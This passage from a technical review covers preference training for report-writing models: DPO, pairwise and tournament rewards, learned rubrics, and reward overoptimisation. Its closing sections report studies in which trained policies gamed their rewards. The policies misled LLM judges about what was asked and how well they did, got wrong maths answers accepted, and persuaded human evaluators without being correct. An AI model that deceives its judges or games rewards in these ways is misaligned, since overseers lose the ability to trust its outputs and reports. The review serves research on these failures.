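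Guo and colleagues object that such additions can work against the purpose of preference training, and propose a different correction. They show that the DPO loss has the same gradient as the sum of two terms. The first raises or lowers each output's probability according to how often it wins. The second keeps the policy close to the reference model and needs no labels. Standard DPO applies the second term only to the outputs in the pairs, so their absolute probabilities can drift. Applying it to every possible text would prevent this, but it is impossible to compute.

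Guo and colleagues' method, PRO, treats all the texts outside the dataset as one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the texts in it. With long reports, this hyper response has almost all the probability under both the policy and the reference model. The ratio of its probabilities under the two models therefore stays close to 1 and provides a fixed point for measuring whether each report's probability rises or falls. Guo and colleagues report that PRO reduces the drift and performs at least as well as DPO. The theory applies to texts of any length, but a developer would need to test PRO on reports of several thousand tokens.

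### Search results and outdated pairs

A research trajectory contains a lot of text that the policy didn't write. If the winning trajectory includes pages from Eastmere's annual report, a careless implementation of DPO would train the policy to predict the annual report. Yamada and colleagues exclude text returned by the search tool from the loss, though the policy still reads it. They don't report what happens without this step, but it follows from the mathematics of DPO. For a given query, the search engine returns a page with the same probability whichever model sent the query, so the page's probability cancels in π/π<sub>ref</sub>, leaving only the tokens that the policy wrote.

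Outdated pairs are harder to deal with because fresh ones cost money. WebThinker's problem-solving results agree with Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that online DPO beats offline DPO, but WebThinker did not test offline DPO on reports. Every fresh trajectory from a research agent also needs new searches. In *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), training an 8-billion-parameter agent with GRPO for 50 steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. Training on stored trajectories adds no search fees beyond those already paid to produce them.

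### DPO compared with reinforcement learning

Zhou and colleagues argue that research agents don't need expensive online reinforcement learning. They trained a model with SFT and then with offline DPO on about 21,000 pairs. For each task, an LLM judge scored several trajectories, and the researchers paired each of the two best with each of the two worst. DPO improved on SFT by 1.0 to 3.9 points on six benchmarks.

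All six benchmarks require short answers, so they do not test report writing. The comparison with reinforcement learning is also loose, because the systems differ in their training data as well as their algorithms. On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the DPO model scored 26.6, slightly above the 25.5 of WebSailor-32B, a larger model trained with reinforcement learning. But WebExplorer-8B, also trained with reinforcement learning and about the same size as the DPO model, scored 31.8.

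Studies of reports don't settle the question either. Ye and colleagues tried GRPO in preliminary experiments and had limited success, which they attribute to sparse rewards that are hard to determine, but give no figures. Lv and colleagues consider pairwise labels too coarse to train a report writer directly, so they used the labels to train a rubric writer and used its rubrics in reinforcement learning. They did not test DPO on the same pairs.

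None of these studies compares DPO with reinforcement learning on research reports using the same starting model, questions and judge. A fair comparison would also have to allow both methods the same number of searches and judgements. Otherwise, one method could produce better results simply because its model was trained on more reports.

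## How can comparisons supply the reward for reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for each report, but the result of a comparison is only which of two reports is better. Developers can get this reward by counting how many of the policy's other reports each one beats, by comparing each report with a reference, or by using past comparisons to train a model that writes scoring criteria. Published systems using each of these methods have improved creative writing and research reports, mostly as measured by LLM judges.

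### Win rates within a group

GRPO already samples several reports on the same question, so a judge can compare them with one another. Each report's reward is its win rate within the group:

reward = w/(K − 1)

where K is the number of reports and w is the number of others that the report beats. GRPO normalises these rewards within the group to get each report's *advantage*, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. Suppose that a judge ranks four reports consistently:

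| Report | Wins | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 1.34 |
| Second | 2 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Third | 1 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |

These numbers depend only on the order of the four reports, so training makes the fourth less likely even when all four are excellent. If all four rest on invented sources, training still makes the most appealing one more likely. If a verifier rejected all four, the model would learn nothing from the group under GRPO, which is better than learning to invent sources more persuasively.

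Separate scores don't fully solve this, because GRPO discards the group's average. Scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6 give exactly the advantages in the table, and so do scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. But a developer who uses scores can watch the average rise or fall during training, whereas the average win rate is always one half because every comparison has one winner and one loser.

Win rates also ignore how far apart the reports are. Used directly as rewards, scores of 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 and 2.0 give advantages of 0.61, 0.58, 0.54 and −1.73, so training reinforces the three good reports almost equally. Win rates would spread their advantages out as in the table, which helps if the judge can tell the three apart and adds noise if it can't.

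Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *ArenaRL* that comparing outputs reveals differences that scoring them separately misses. As a policy improves, its outputs become more alike and their scores fall within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. When the researchers scored the same outputs repeatedly, the random variation was about as large as the differences between outputs. Dividing the scores by their small standard deviation then magnifies this noise.

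Win rates don't remove this risk. If four reports are equally good and the judge picks winners at random, their six comparisons produce six wins, which can't be divided equally among four reports. GRPO therefore always scores some reports above others, and gives these accidental differences as much weight as real ones. Zhang and colleagues also have each pair judged in both orders to cancel any preference for either position, which doubles the number of judgements.

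### The cost of comparing every pair

Comparing every pair in a group of eight reports takes 28 comparisons, while scoring each report separately takes only eight scores. Doubling the size of the group roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) calls this quadratic growth prohibitive.

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the extra comparisons are worthwhile for research reports. The team, which is not the one behind *JudgmentBench*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search the web and write eight reports per question. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged the reports using a rubric that GPT-4o had written for each question. Some runs scored each report separately, others compared every pair, and others held knockout tournaments.

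In the simplest tournament, the researchers randomly pair the eight reports. The winner of each pair gains a point and advances until one report is left, which takes seven comparisons. The researchers repeat the tournament with new pairings and scale the total points from 0 to 1. The table shows scores on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions, after one and two passes through the training data. The judge used in training also produced these scores.

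| Source of the reward | Comparisons or scores per question | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| Separate scores, average of five methods | 8 or more | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Separate scores, best method at that stage | 8 or more | 42.8 | 50.7 |
| Every pair | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockout tournaments | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

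Comparing every pair beat all five scoring methods after one pass, but after two it only matched the best of them, GDPO, which normalises the scores for each criterion separately before combining them. Comparing every pair also made training much slower, taking 88.6 hours against an average of 11.5 for separate scores.

The tournaments look better still, but their results are erratic. Between the first and second passes, the version with three tournaments lost 4.5 points while the version with four gained 8.7. Yang and colleagues ran each version once, so a lead of a few points could be luck. They also tried several tournament designs, and picking the best afterwards overstates how well a developer should expect a new run to do.

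The researchers rescored the models from the first pass with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 to check whether the models had only learned one judge's preferences. Comparing every pair still beat the best scoring method, by 35.5 to 33.5, and the knockout versions scored between 38.6 and 43.1. This is evidence that the gains go beyond a single judge, although both judges belong to the Qwen family and may share some preferences.

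Other designs reduce the number of comparisons by choosing opponents carefully. If a knockout pairs reports at random, the two best may meet in the first round, which eliminates one of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore rank the reports first. They generate one report by always choosing the most probable next token, compare each of the others with it, and use the results to keep strong reports apart in the early rounds. For eight reports, this takes seven comparisons for the initial ranking and seven for the knockout, half as many as comparing every pair. They say the final ranking is nearly as accurate as one based on every pair.

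*Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new output with the best, median and worst of those already finished, so judging can begin before the whole group is ready. It fits Bradley–Terry scores to the results, so beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. Raw win rates would be misleading because an output that faces stronger opponents wins less often. The Bradley–Terry model again assumes that one hidden score per output can explain the judge's choices.

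### Comparing with a reference

A simpler way to save comparisons is to match every output against the same reference. Jia and colleagues did this for the creative-writing model Writing-Zero. Their algorithm, bootstrapped relative policy optimisation (BRPO), takes its reference from the policy's own current outputs:

1. The policy writes a group of texts for one prompt.
2. The algorithm picks one of them at random as a temporary reference.
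3. A judge compares the other texts with the reference.
4. A text that beats the reference receives +1 and one that doesn't receives −1. BRPO uses these values directly as advantages, without normalising them.
5. If the results are too one-sided, the algorithm drops the prompt from that batch.

When a prompt has 16 texts, the researchers keep it only if 4 to 12 of them beat the reference. If the judge ranks the texts consistently, a randomly chosen reference meets this condition a little over half the time. The rule prevents an unusually good or bad reference from giving nearly all the texts the same reward.

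BRPO is closely related to the group win rate. Leaving aside the dropped prompts, a text's average reward over all possible references is

(+1) × win rate + (−1) × (1 − win rate) = 2 × win rate − 1

BRPO therefore estimates the same quantity from 15 comparisons instead of the 120 that a full comparison of 16 texts would need. The estimate is noisier, since each text's reward depends on a single opponent. BRPO also has the same weakness when every report in a group is false. Half of them can beat the false reference, and training will favour that half.

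Jia and colleagues compared BRPO with ordinary GRPO, which used scores from a conventional reward model. Both runs started from the pretrained model Qwen3-32B-Base. The researchers tested the resulting models on WritingBench, a public benchmark scored by an LLM judge, and on an in-house test scored by a reward model. They had trained this reward model on human preferences and found that it agreed closely with people.

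| Training | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Reward model with GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Pairwise judge with BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |

A different method does better on each test. The researchers trust the in-house result because the GRPO model's texts, which scored highest on WritingBench, had become largely unreadable. Writing-Zero's texts were also about 30 per cent shorter and contained about one seventh as much self-justification.

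People compared outputs from a second BRPO model, Writing-R1, with those from the fine-tuned model it started from. On 166 prompts, they preferred Writing-R1 47 times and the fine-tuned model 13 times, and saw no difference on the rest. Against a version trained with GRPO and the reward model, Writing-R1 won 28 times and lost 18, a smaller lead that could easily be chance.

The pairwise judge trained a better policy than the reward model did, even though it was less accurate. It matched 57.5 per cent of recorded preferences on cultural and creative writing, against 64.7 per cent for the reward model, and also did worse on everyday writing. The researchers had trained the judge on far fewer examples and stopped its training early. The result suggests that a judge's accuracy on recorded preferences is a poor guide to how well it will train a policy. But the two runs differed in both the judge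 and the algorithm, so they don't show which one produced the better policy.

*Tournament Style RL*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares each new output with every answer in a small, fixed set. The researchers collect answers of varying quality for this set and rank them before training. An output's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The paper's summary reports clearly better results than existing methods on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the outputs blind also judged the method's outputs to be better.

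A fixed set of reference reports makes rewards comparable across training steps. Suppose a policy's new reports beat an average of three out of ten references, and later beat an average of seven. The policy has then improved by the judge's standard, but group win rates would average one half both times. Because the same ten references serve the whole run, a developer could also pay experts to check them carefully. This would give the judge better reports to compare against, but its verdicts would still not be verifiable, because it might prefer a false report to a carefully checked one.

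The disadvantage is that if the policy improves until every new report beats all ten references, all the rewards are 1 and GRPO has no differences to learn from. Jia and colleagues rejected references from earlier in training for a similar reason, since comparisons with outdated, weaker texts teach an improving policy less. For research reports, references on one question are also little use for judging answers to another, so a developer would need a ranked set for every training question, or a judge that can compare reports on different subjects.

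### Why one score may not be enough

All of these methods give each report a single score. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong form of reward for open-ended tasks. A single score can't represent cyclic preferences, and it hides the trade-offs between aspects of quality, so training tends to improve whichever aspect affects the score most.

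Their method uses a preference model that places each output at a point in several planes. In any one plane, the score of output i against output j is

s(i, j) = a<sub>i</sub> a<sub>j</sub> sin(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>)

where a is a point's distance from the centre and θ is its angle. An output beats another if it lies less than half a turn ahead of it. Three outputs spaced evenly around a circle therefore form a cycle, in which each beats one of the others and loses to the third. The model adds up the scores from all the planes, with weights that depend on the prompt, and σ turns the total into a probability of winning.

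During training, Umer and colleagues average each output's score against the rest of its group, separately for each plane. They normalise these averages within the plane and only then combine them into one advantage. A small example shows why the order of these steps matters. Suppose that a judge gives four reports these scores:

| Report | Style | Evidence | Total | Advantage from the total | Advantage when normalised separately |
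|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 1.34 | 0 |
| Second | 6 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Third | 4 | 4.3 | 8.3 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Fourth | 2 | 4.4 | 6.4 | −1.34 | 0 |

The totals follow style almost entirely because the style scores vary more, so training would favour the report with the weakest evidence. If the two criteria are normalised separately and weighted equally, they cancel out. This preserves the influence of evidence only if differences of 0.1 in the evidence scores reflect real differences in quality. If they are noise in the judge's scores, normalisation gives that noise as much influence as style.

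The method also monitors which planes account for the differences between outputs. If one plane begins to dominate, a controller reduces that plane's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

This training gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-corrected win rate of 56.5 per cent on AlpacaEval, compared with 41.9 per cent for GRPO with a conventional reward model of the same size. Using only one plane reduced the win rate to 44.2 per cent. Normalising all the planes together instead of separately reduced it by about 4 points, and switching off the controller reduced it by 3.7 points.

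These results support keeping several aspects of quality separate, but provide little evidence about cycles. A single plane can already represent a cycle, yet it brought only a small improvement. Averaging over the group also removes perfect cycles. If three reports beat one another in turn by equal margins, each has an average score of zero, just as each would have a win rate of one half, and the policy learns nothing from them. The evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter policy and an LLM judge of general chat, so the benefit for research reports remains uncertain. Adding planes also won't teach the preference model to recognise weak evidence if it hasn't already learned to.

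### Turning comparisons into rubrics

A rubric also separates the aspects of quality, but it describes them in words that a developer can read. Lv and colleagues used their experts' comparisons of reports to train a *rubric generator*, a model that writes a separate rubric for each question. Once trained, it can write rubrics for new questions without more work from the experts.

An LLM judge rates a report on each criterion from 1 to 10, and the researchers rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The report's score is then the weighted average

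S = (w<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>v<sub>n</sub>) / (w<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>)

where w is a criterion's weight and v is the report's rating on it. For example, a rubric for the question about Eastmere's free buses might give weight 3 to comparison with other towns and weight 1 to correct arithmetic. If Report A's ratings are 0.2 and 1.0, its score is (0.6 + 1.0)/4 = 0.40. If Report B's are 0.8 and 0.3, its score is (2.4 + 0.3)/4 = 0.68.

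If the experts preferred Report B, this rubric has ranked the pair correctly. Swapping the two weights would raise Report A's score to 0.80 and lower Report B's to 0.43, and the rubric would be wrong. The generator learns by writing several rubrics for a question and receiving a reward for each one:

R = λ<sub>pref</sub>R<sub>pref</sub> + λ<sub>llm</sub>R<sub>llm</sub> + R<sub>fmt</sub>

R<sub>pref</sub> is +1 if the rubric gives the experts' choice the higher score and −1 if it doesn't. R<sub>llm</sub> is an LLM judge's rating of the rubric itself, for qualities such as coherence and coverage. R<sub>fmt</sub> is −1 if a program can't read the rubric and 0 otherwise. The two λs weight the first two parts, and GRPO trains the generator to increase the total reward.

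Most of the benefit came from the experts' choices. A generator trained with R<sub>pref</sub> but without R<sub>llm</sub> matched the experts on 64.8 per cent of test pairs, close to the 65.7 per cent with both. A generator trained with R<sub>llm</sub> but without R<sub>pref</sub> matched them on 61.5 per cent, little better than rubrics from GPT-5.

Lv and colleagues then used the rubrics to train a report writer. For each question, the generator writes a rubric, an LLM judge uses it to score several of the writer's reports, and GRPO uses the scores as rewards. The base model, Tongyi-DeepResearch, followed a fixed workflow in which the same model searches, updates its notes and plan, and drafts the report. The table compares sources of rubrics with the model and workflow held constant.

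| Rubrics used to train the report writer | Match with the experts | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (no training) | not applicable | 41.8 |
| General rubric written by people | 49% | 42.9 |
| Written by GPT-5 | 61% | 43.4 |
| Written by a generator trained with SFT | 60% | 43.4 |
| Written by a generator trained on the experts' choices | 66% | 49.3 |

The learned rubrics raised the score by 7.5 points, compared with 1.6 for GPT-5's rubrics. This is the strongest evidence among these studies that expert comparisons can improve a report writer through reinforcement learning. The learned rubrics matched the experts only about 5 percentage points more often than GPT-5's did, yet the reports improved much more. One possible reason is that small errors in a reward accumulate when a policy trains against it for many steps.

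The workflow also affected the results. In a simpler workflow, where the model alternates between reasoning and searching before it writes, training with the learned rubrics raised the score from 40.5 to 45.2.

LLM judges produced all these benchmark scores by rating comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability. The learned rubrics improved all four, especially comprehensiveness and depth, which each rose by more than 9 points. None of these criteria directly measures whether the claims in a report are true.

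### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the policy learns to satisfy it. If every report earns full marks for comparing Eastmere with another town, that criterion no longer separates good reports from bad ones. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) therefore updates the rubrics while the policy trains. A language model reads several of the policy's current reports on a question, along with the existing criteria, and writes new criteria for strengths and faults the old ones miss. The system keeps the criteria that best separate the current reports.

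These rubrics can reward a useful line of research that nobody anticipated when training began, or penalise a bad habit that the policy has just developed. But what counts as a strength or a fault depends on a model's judgement. The generator of Lv and colleagues bases its criteria on experts' choices instead, but it was trained on reports written before the policy's training, so its criteria may not cover new habits. A developer could combine the two approaches by collecting fresh expert comparisons during training and updating the generator with them, though this would take more expert time.

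Lv and colleagues list a DeepResearch Bench score of 43.4 for DR Tulu, below their own 49.3. They describe it as a reference point because DR Tulu uses a smaller base model and a different workflow. They also list a score of 40.6 for a version of WebThinker trained with DPO. The same caution applies to that score, so it is not evidence that reinforcement learning works better than DPO.

The same model can receive very different scores on this benchmark from different judges. Yang and colleagues trained a model for one pass by comparing every pair, and it scored 46.3 with one judge and 35.5 with the other. That gap of nearly 11 points is larger than the 7.5 points that learned rubrics added to Tongyi-DeepResearch's score.

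## What happens when a model is optimised hard against unverifiable judgements?

When developers train a model for a long time against judgements that nobody can check, the judge's scores often keep rising after quality has stopped improving or begun to fall. Researchers have found this with reward models, LLM judges and DPO. In one experiment, policies learned to produce outputs that also fooled the gold judge. None of these experiments trained a model to write research reports, but a model trained to write them would be scored by the same kind of judge.

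### Choosing the best of 16 reports

The simplest way to optimise against a judge involves no training. In *best-of-n sampling*, a policy writes n reports on a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that

score = quality + appeal

where appeal covers everything that pleases the judge without making a report better, such as a confident ending. Suppose also that quality and appeal vary independently from one report to the next, and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

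On average, the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's lead in score divides between quality and appeal in proportion to their variances:

gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(appeal))

The table gives the average gains, measured in standard deviations of quality.

| Variance of appeal | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain in appeal |
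|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Equal to that of quality | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Four times that of quality | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

Even in the last row, where appeal makes up four fifths of the winner's lead, the chosen report is better than average. Choosing from a larger pool of 1,000 reports would raise the gain in quality from 0.79 to 1.45. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove a version of this formula and point out that quality would always rise with the score if independent noise of this kind were the judge's only flaw.

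### Why training can do worse

Training changes what the policy writes, whereas selection can only pick from reports it already writes. Under the same assumptions, the optimal policy for RLHF or DPO raises average quality by Var(quality)/β and average appeal by Var(appeal)/β. The gain is split between quality and appeal in the same proportions as before, but is much larger. If quality has a variance of 1 and appeal a variance of 4, at β = 0.1 quality would have to rise by 10 standard deviations and appeal by 20 of its own.

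No real policy could improve that much. Quality soon reaches a limit because good evidence is hard to find. After that, the policy can still gain reward by making reports more appealing, for example by ending them confidently, which is possible in any report.

Appeal is often quicker to learn as well. Suppose that comparing Eastmere with another town adds 2 points to a report's score, but the policy does this in only 2 of 100 reports. A firm ending adds 1 point and occurs in 50. Firm endings then add 50 points in total and comparisons add 4, so training reinforces the endings far more often. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found a similar pattern in maths training. A policy first exploited the flaw with the highest product of two rates: how often the policy already produced it and how often the judge accepted it.

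Training can also make quality and appeal conflict. Report B's comparison with Westmere weakens the case for free buses, so a model rewarded for firm conclusions may score higher by leaving the comparison out, even though this makes the report worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *overoptimisation* as the stage of training at which a higher reward means lower true quality.

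### The rise and fall of a reward model's usefulness

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small reward model, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked how the gold judge scored the policy's outputs.

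The gold score first rose and then fell, although the small reward model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − γd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − γ log d)

The constant α describes the early gains, and γ describes how quickly the reward model's errors overtake them. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2γ) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 outputs per prompt, and the formula correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 outputs.

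Reinforcement learning initially needed a larger rise in the small reward model's score than best-of-n did to produce the same gold score, but it eventually reached a higher peak. Training can teach a policy to write better outputs as well as more appealing ones, so a developer who stops at the right time may do better with training than with selection, although that time is hard to recognise without a gold judge.

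Larger reward models and more labels both reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Lv and colleagues collected 5,651 pairs of reports, less than three times that number. The threshold may be lower for newer models and higher for long reports.

A KL penalty helped less than its role in the theory suggests. It made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would, but it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

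Collecting fresh labels during the run looks more promising. If a developer collects new comparisons and retrains the reward model k times, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gain of γd log k, provided the constants stay the same and the distances add across rounds. Four rounds would add about 1.4γd. Retraining corrects errors that appear when the policy starts writing unfamiliar outputs, but not the steady loss to noise, which is part of α.

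The experiment treats the gold judge's preferences as the truth. It therefore measures how far a reward model departs from its labeller, but not how far the labels differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. It matters a great deal for reports, because fresh labels from readers who share a bias will repeat that bias.

### Does DPO avoid the problem?

Having no separate reward model to exploit does not make DPO safer, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss stops widening a pair's margin once it is wide enough. They tried seven strengths of the KL penalty for each combination of model size and method. GPT-4, as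 the gold judge, compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference model, and the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these results. With a weak penalty, many policies peaked a quarter of the way through their first pass over the training data (an *epoch*) and got worse over the rest of it, even though every pair was new to them. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was less prone to the problem than DPO, as its theory predicts, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

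DPO is vulnerable partly because the policy itself acts as the reward model, so any mistaken preference it learns from the labels directly changes what it writes.

Second, the labels leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose two judges disagree about Reports A and B, so the dataset contains the pair once in each direction, and the reference model writes both equally often. DPO's loss is then lowest when the policy also writes them equally often. A policy that writes each report half of the time achieves this minimum, but so does one that writes both equally rarely and nearly always produces a third text that no judge has seen. In RLHF, the reward model would at least score the third text, though perhaps wrongly.

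Rafailov and colleagues confirmed that this can happen in a small artificial task with a single preference pair, where DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair. With real summaries, some fall in the probability of the chosen outputs went with better results, and only a larger fall went with worse ones, so a developer shouldn't treat every such fall as a fault.

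For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs correlated much with its win rate, so they gave little warning of the decline. Correcting for length didn't prevent it. A developer who applies DPO to reports would therefore need to save several versions of the policy during the first epoch, generate reports from each, and have somebody compare them. That person's judgement would also be unverifiable, but it would at least be about the policy's current reports.

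The summaries in this study were much shorter than research reports, so a quarter of an epoch is not a rule for when to stop. The models were also small, and the larger ones declined less. GPT-4's preference for longer summaries may have hidden some of the decline, if the policies wrote longer summaries as training went on.

### LLM judges that reason

Today's LLM judges are far more capable than the reward models of 2022, and many reason in writing before giving a verdict. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether this makes them safer to train against. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored outputs from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores.

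Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, after learning to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then training with GRPO. The researchers then used each judge to train three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO on general instructions. The table shows what happened when policies trained against some of the judges, and how closely those judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test set (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

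| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 4B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 85.1 | Failed to reach a high level |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most received close to the maximum score from the judge used in training while the gold judge's scores fell. With larger training judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. KL penalties of several strengths and rubrics written by the gold judge didn't prevent the fall either.

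A judge's accuracy on existing outputs was a poor guide to the results of training, as in Jia and colleagues' experiment. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed in accuracy by less than one point, but the policies trained against them behaved very differently. Lv and colleagues' 66 per cent match with experts was also measured on existing outputs.

The apparent success in the last two rows of the table is misleading. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from one of these policies and found that, instead of doing what users asked, all of them contained text that misled the judge about the task and about how well the policy had done it. The gold judge already had instructions to look out for manipulation, and it still gave high scores after the researchers added warnings about this specific strategy.

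The strategy appeared late in training. Gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, probably because the policies had found what worked. Anyone who stopped training at step 600 could have concluded that reasoning judges were safe.

#### The same test with comparisons

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with judges that compared two outputs, the setup closest to comparing reports. The fine-tuned judges had 8 billion parameters and agreed with the gold judge on 90.0 per cent of pairs without reasoning and 94.8 per cent with it. The researchers trained a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, using each output's win rate within its group as the reward. This took about six times as long as training with scores, so they ran it on a smaller scale.

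Training with the non-reasoning judge again led to severe reward hacking. Training with the reasoning judge produced a policy that scored 90.8 per cent on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, while OpenAI's much stronger model o3 scored 92.4. On difficult prompts, including software and maths questions, the policy scored 86.2 and o3 scored 86.8.

These scores are adjusted for differences in style. Without that adjustment, the trained policy scored 99.2 on creative writing. It again won by misleading the judge, including about what the user had asked for. The deception worked even though the judge, GPT-4.1, had not been used in training.

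The most likely explanation is that the smaller judges inherited the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to exploit a smaller judge could exploit the gold judge too. Policies trained against smaller judges that reasoned without imitating the gold judge had less chance to learn those weaknesses, so the gold judge could still detect their hacking. Liu and colleagues put more weight on the benefit of detailed supervision, but their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

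This result makes it harder to trust improvements measured only by LLM judges, including most of the gains for report writers on DeepResearch Bench. It doesn't show that those gains are false. The report-writing experiments used different rewards and often shorter training, and a person would have noticed outputs as strange as the ones Liu and colleagues found. But a report could mislead less obviously by claiming that its author had checked every figure against official records. Both a reader and a judge with no access to the records could believe this claim.

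### Testing an LLM judge against known answers

Maths problems allow a cleaner test, because researchers can hide the right answers from the judge and use them afterwards to measure accuracy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems. An LLM judge read each problem and solution, but not the correct answer, and estimated whether the solution was right. GRPO used that estimate as the reward for 150 to 250 steps, with no KL penalty.

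The table shows five of the twelve combinations of policy and judge. Both measures are percentages of the policy's answers to the same 200 new problems, given before training and at step 150.

| Policy | Judge | Answers accepted by the judge | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 62 → 100 | 33 → 2 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 |
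| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 69 → 90 | 61 → 59 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 66 → 78 | 61 → 61 |

Acceptance rose in all eleven combinations for which Wang recorded it. Accuracy didn't detectably improve in any of the twelve, and against the weakest judge it fell almost to zero. There was no clear early improvement of the kind that Gao and colleagues saw. The judges accepted many wrong answers before training began, and the policies learned to produce more of them.

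Flat accuracy could also mean that the policies were too weak to learn or that training was too short. Wang therefore repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward and tested the resulting policies on 500 problems. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its earlier failure to improve was due to the LLM judge. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the LLM judges may not be why it failed to improve earlier.

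Accuracy on the training problems rose in most combinations, which could easily have hidden the failure. The policies sampled their answers with some randomness during training. In the combinations Wang checked, training mainly made them more likely to give the answer that was already most probable. When they always gave their most probable answer, they were right about as often as before training.

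Judges that could better tell right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less by the end of it. Judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from different model families differed widely, so size alone was not enough. Twelve combinations were too few to show whether a judge's own ability or its advantage over the policy determines how quickly hacking begins.

The errors in accepted solutions can be small. One solution correctly calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Report B's percentage is a similar mistake. A research report contains many more such steps than a school maths problem, and most of them depend on sources that the judge hasn't read. Wang's results suggest that a policy could learn to write plausible reports without learning to write true ones. A developer couldn't run the same control on a report writer, though,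 because there is no correct report to use as the reward.

### People as judges

Models can learn to mislead human judges too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) had people evaluate a model's answers to questions and its computer programs. Training against an imperfect reward taught the model to exploit the evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when it was wrong, but didn't make its work more correct.

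The researchers also trained the model with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, but people's approval rose only slightly, or even fell. In question answering, this training did not improve the model's explanations, and the evaluators often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure.

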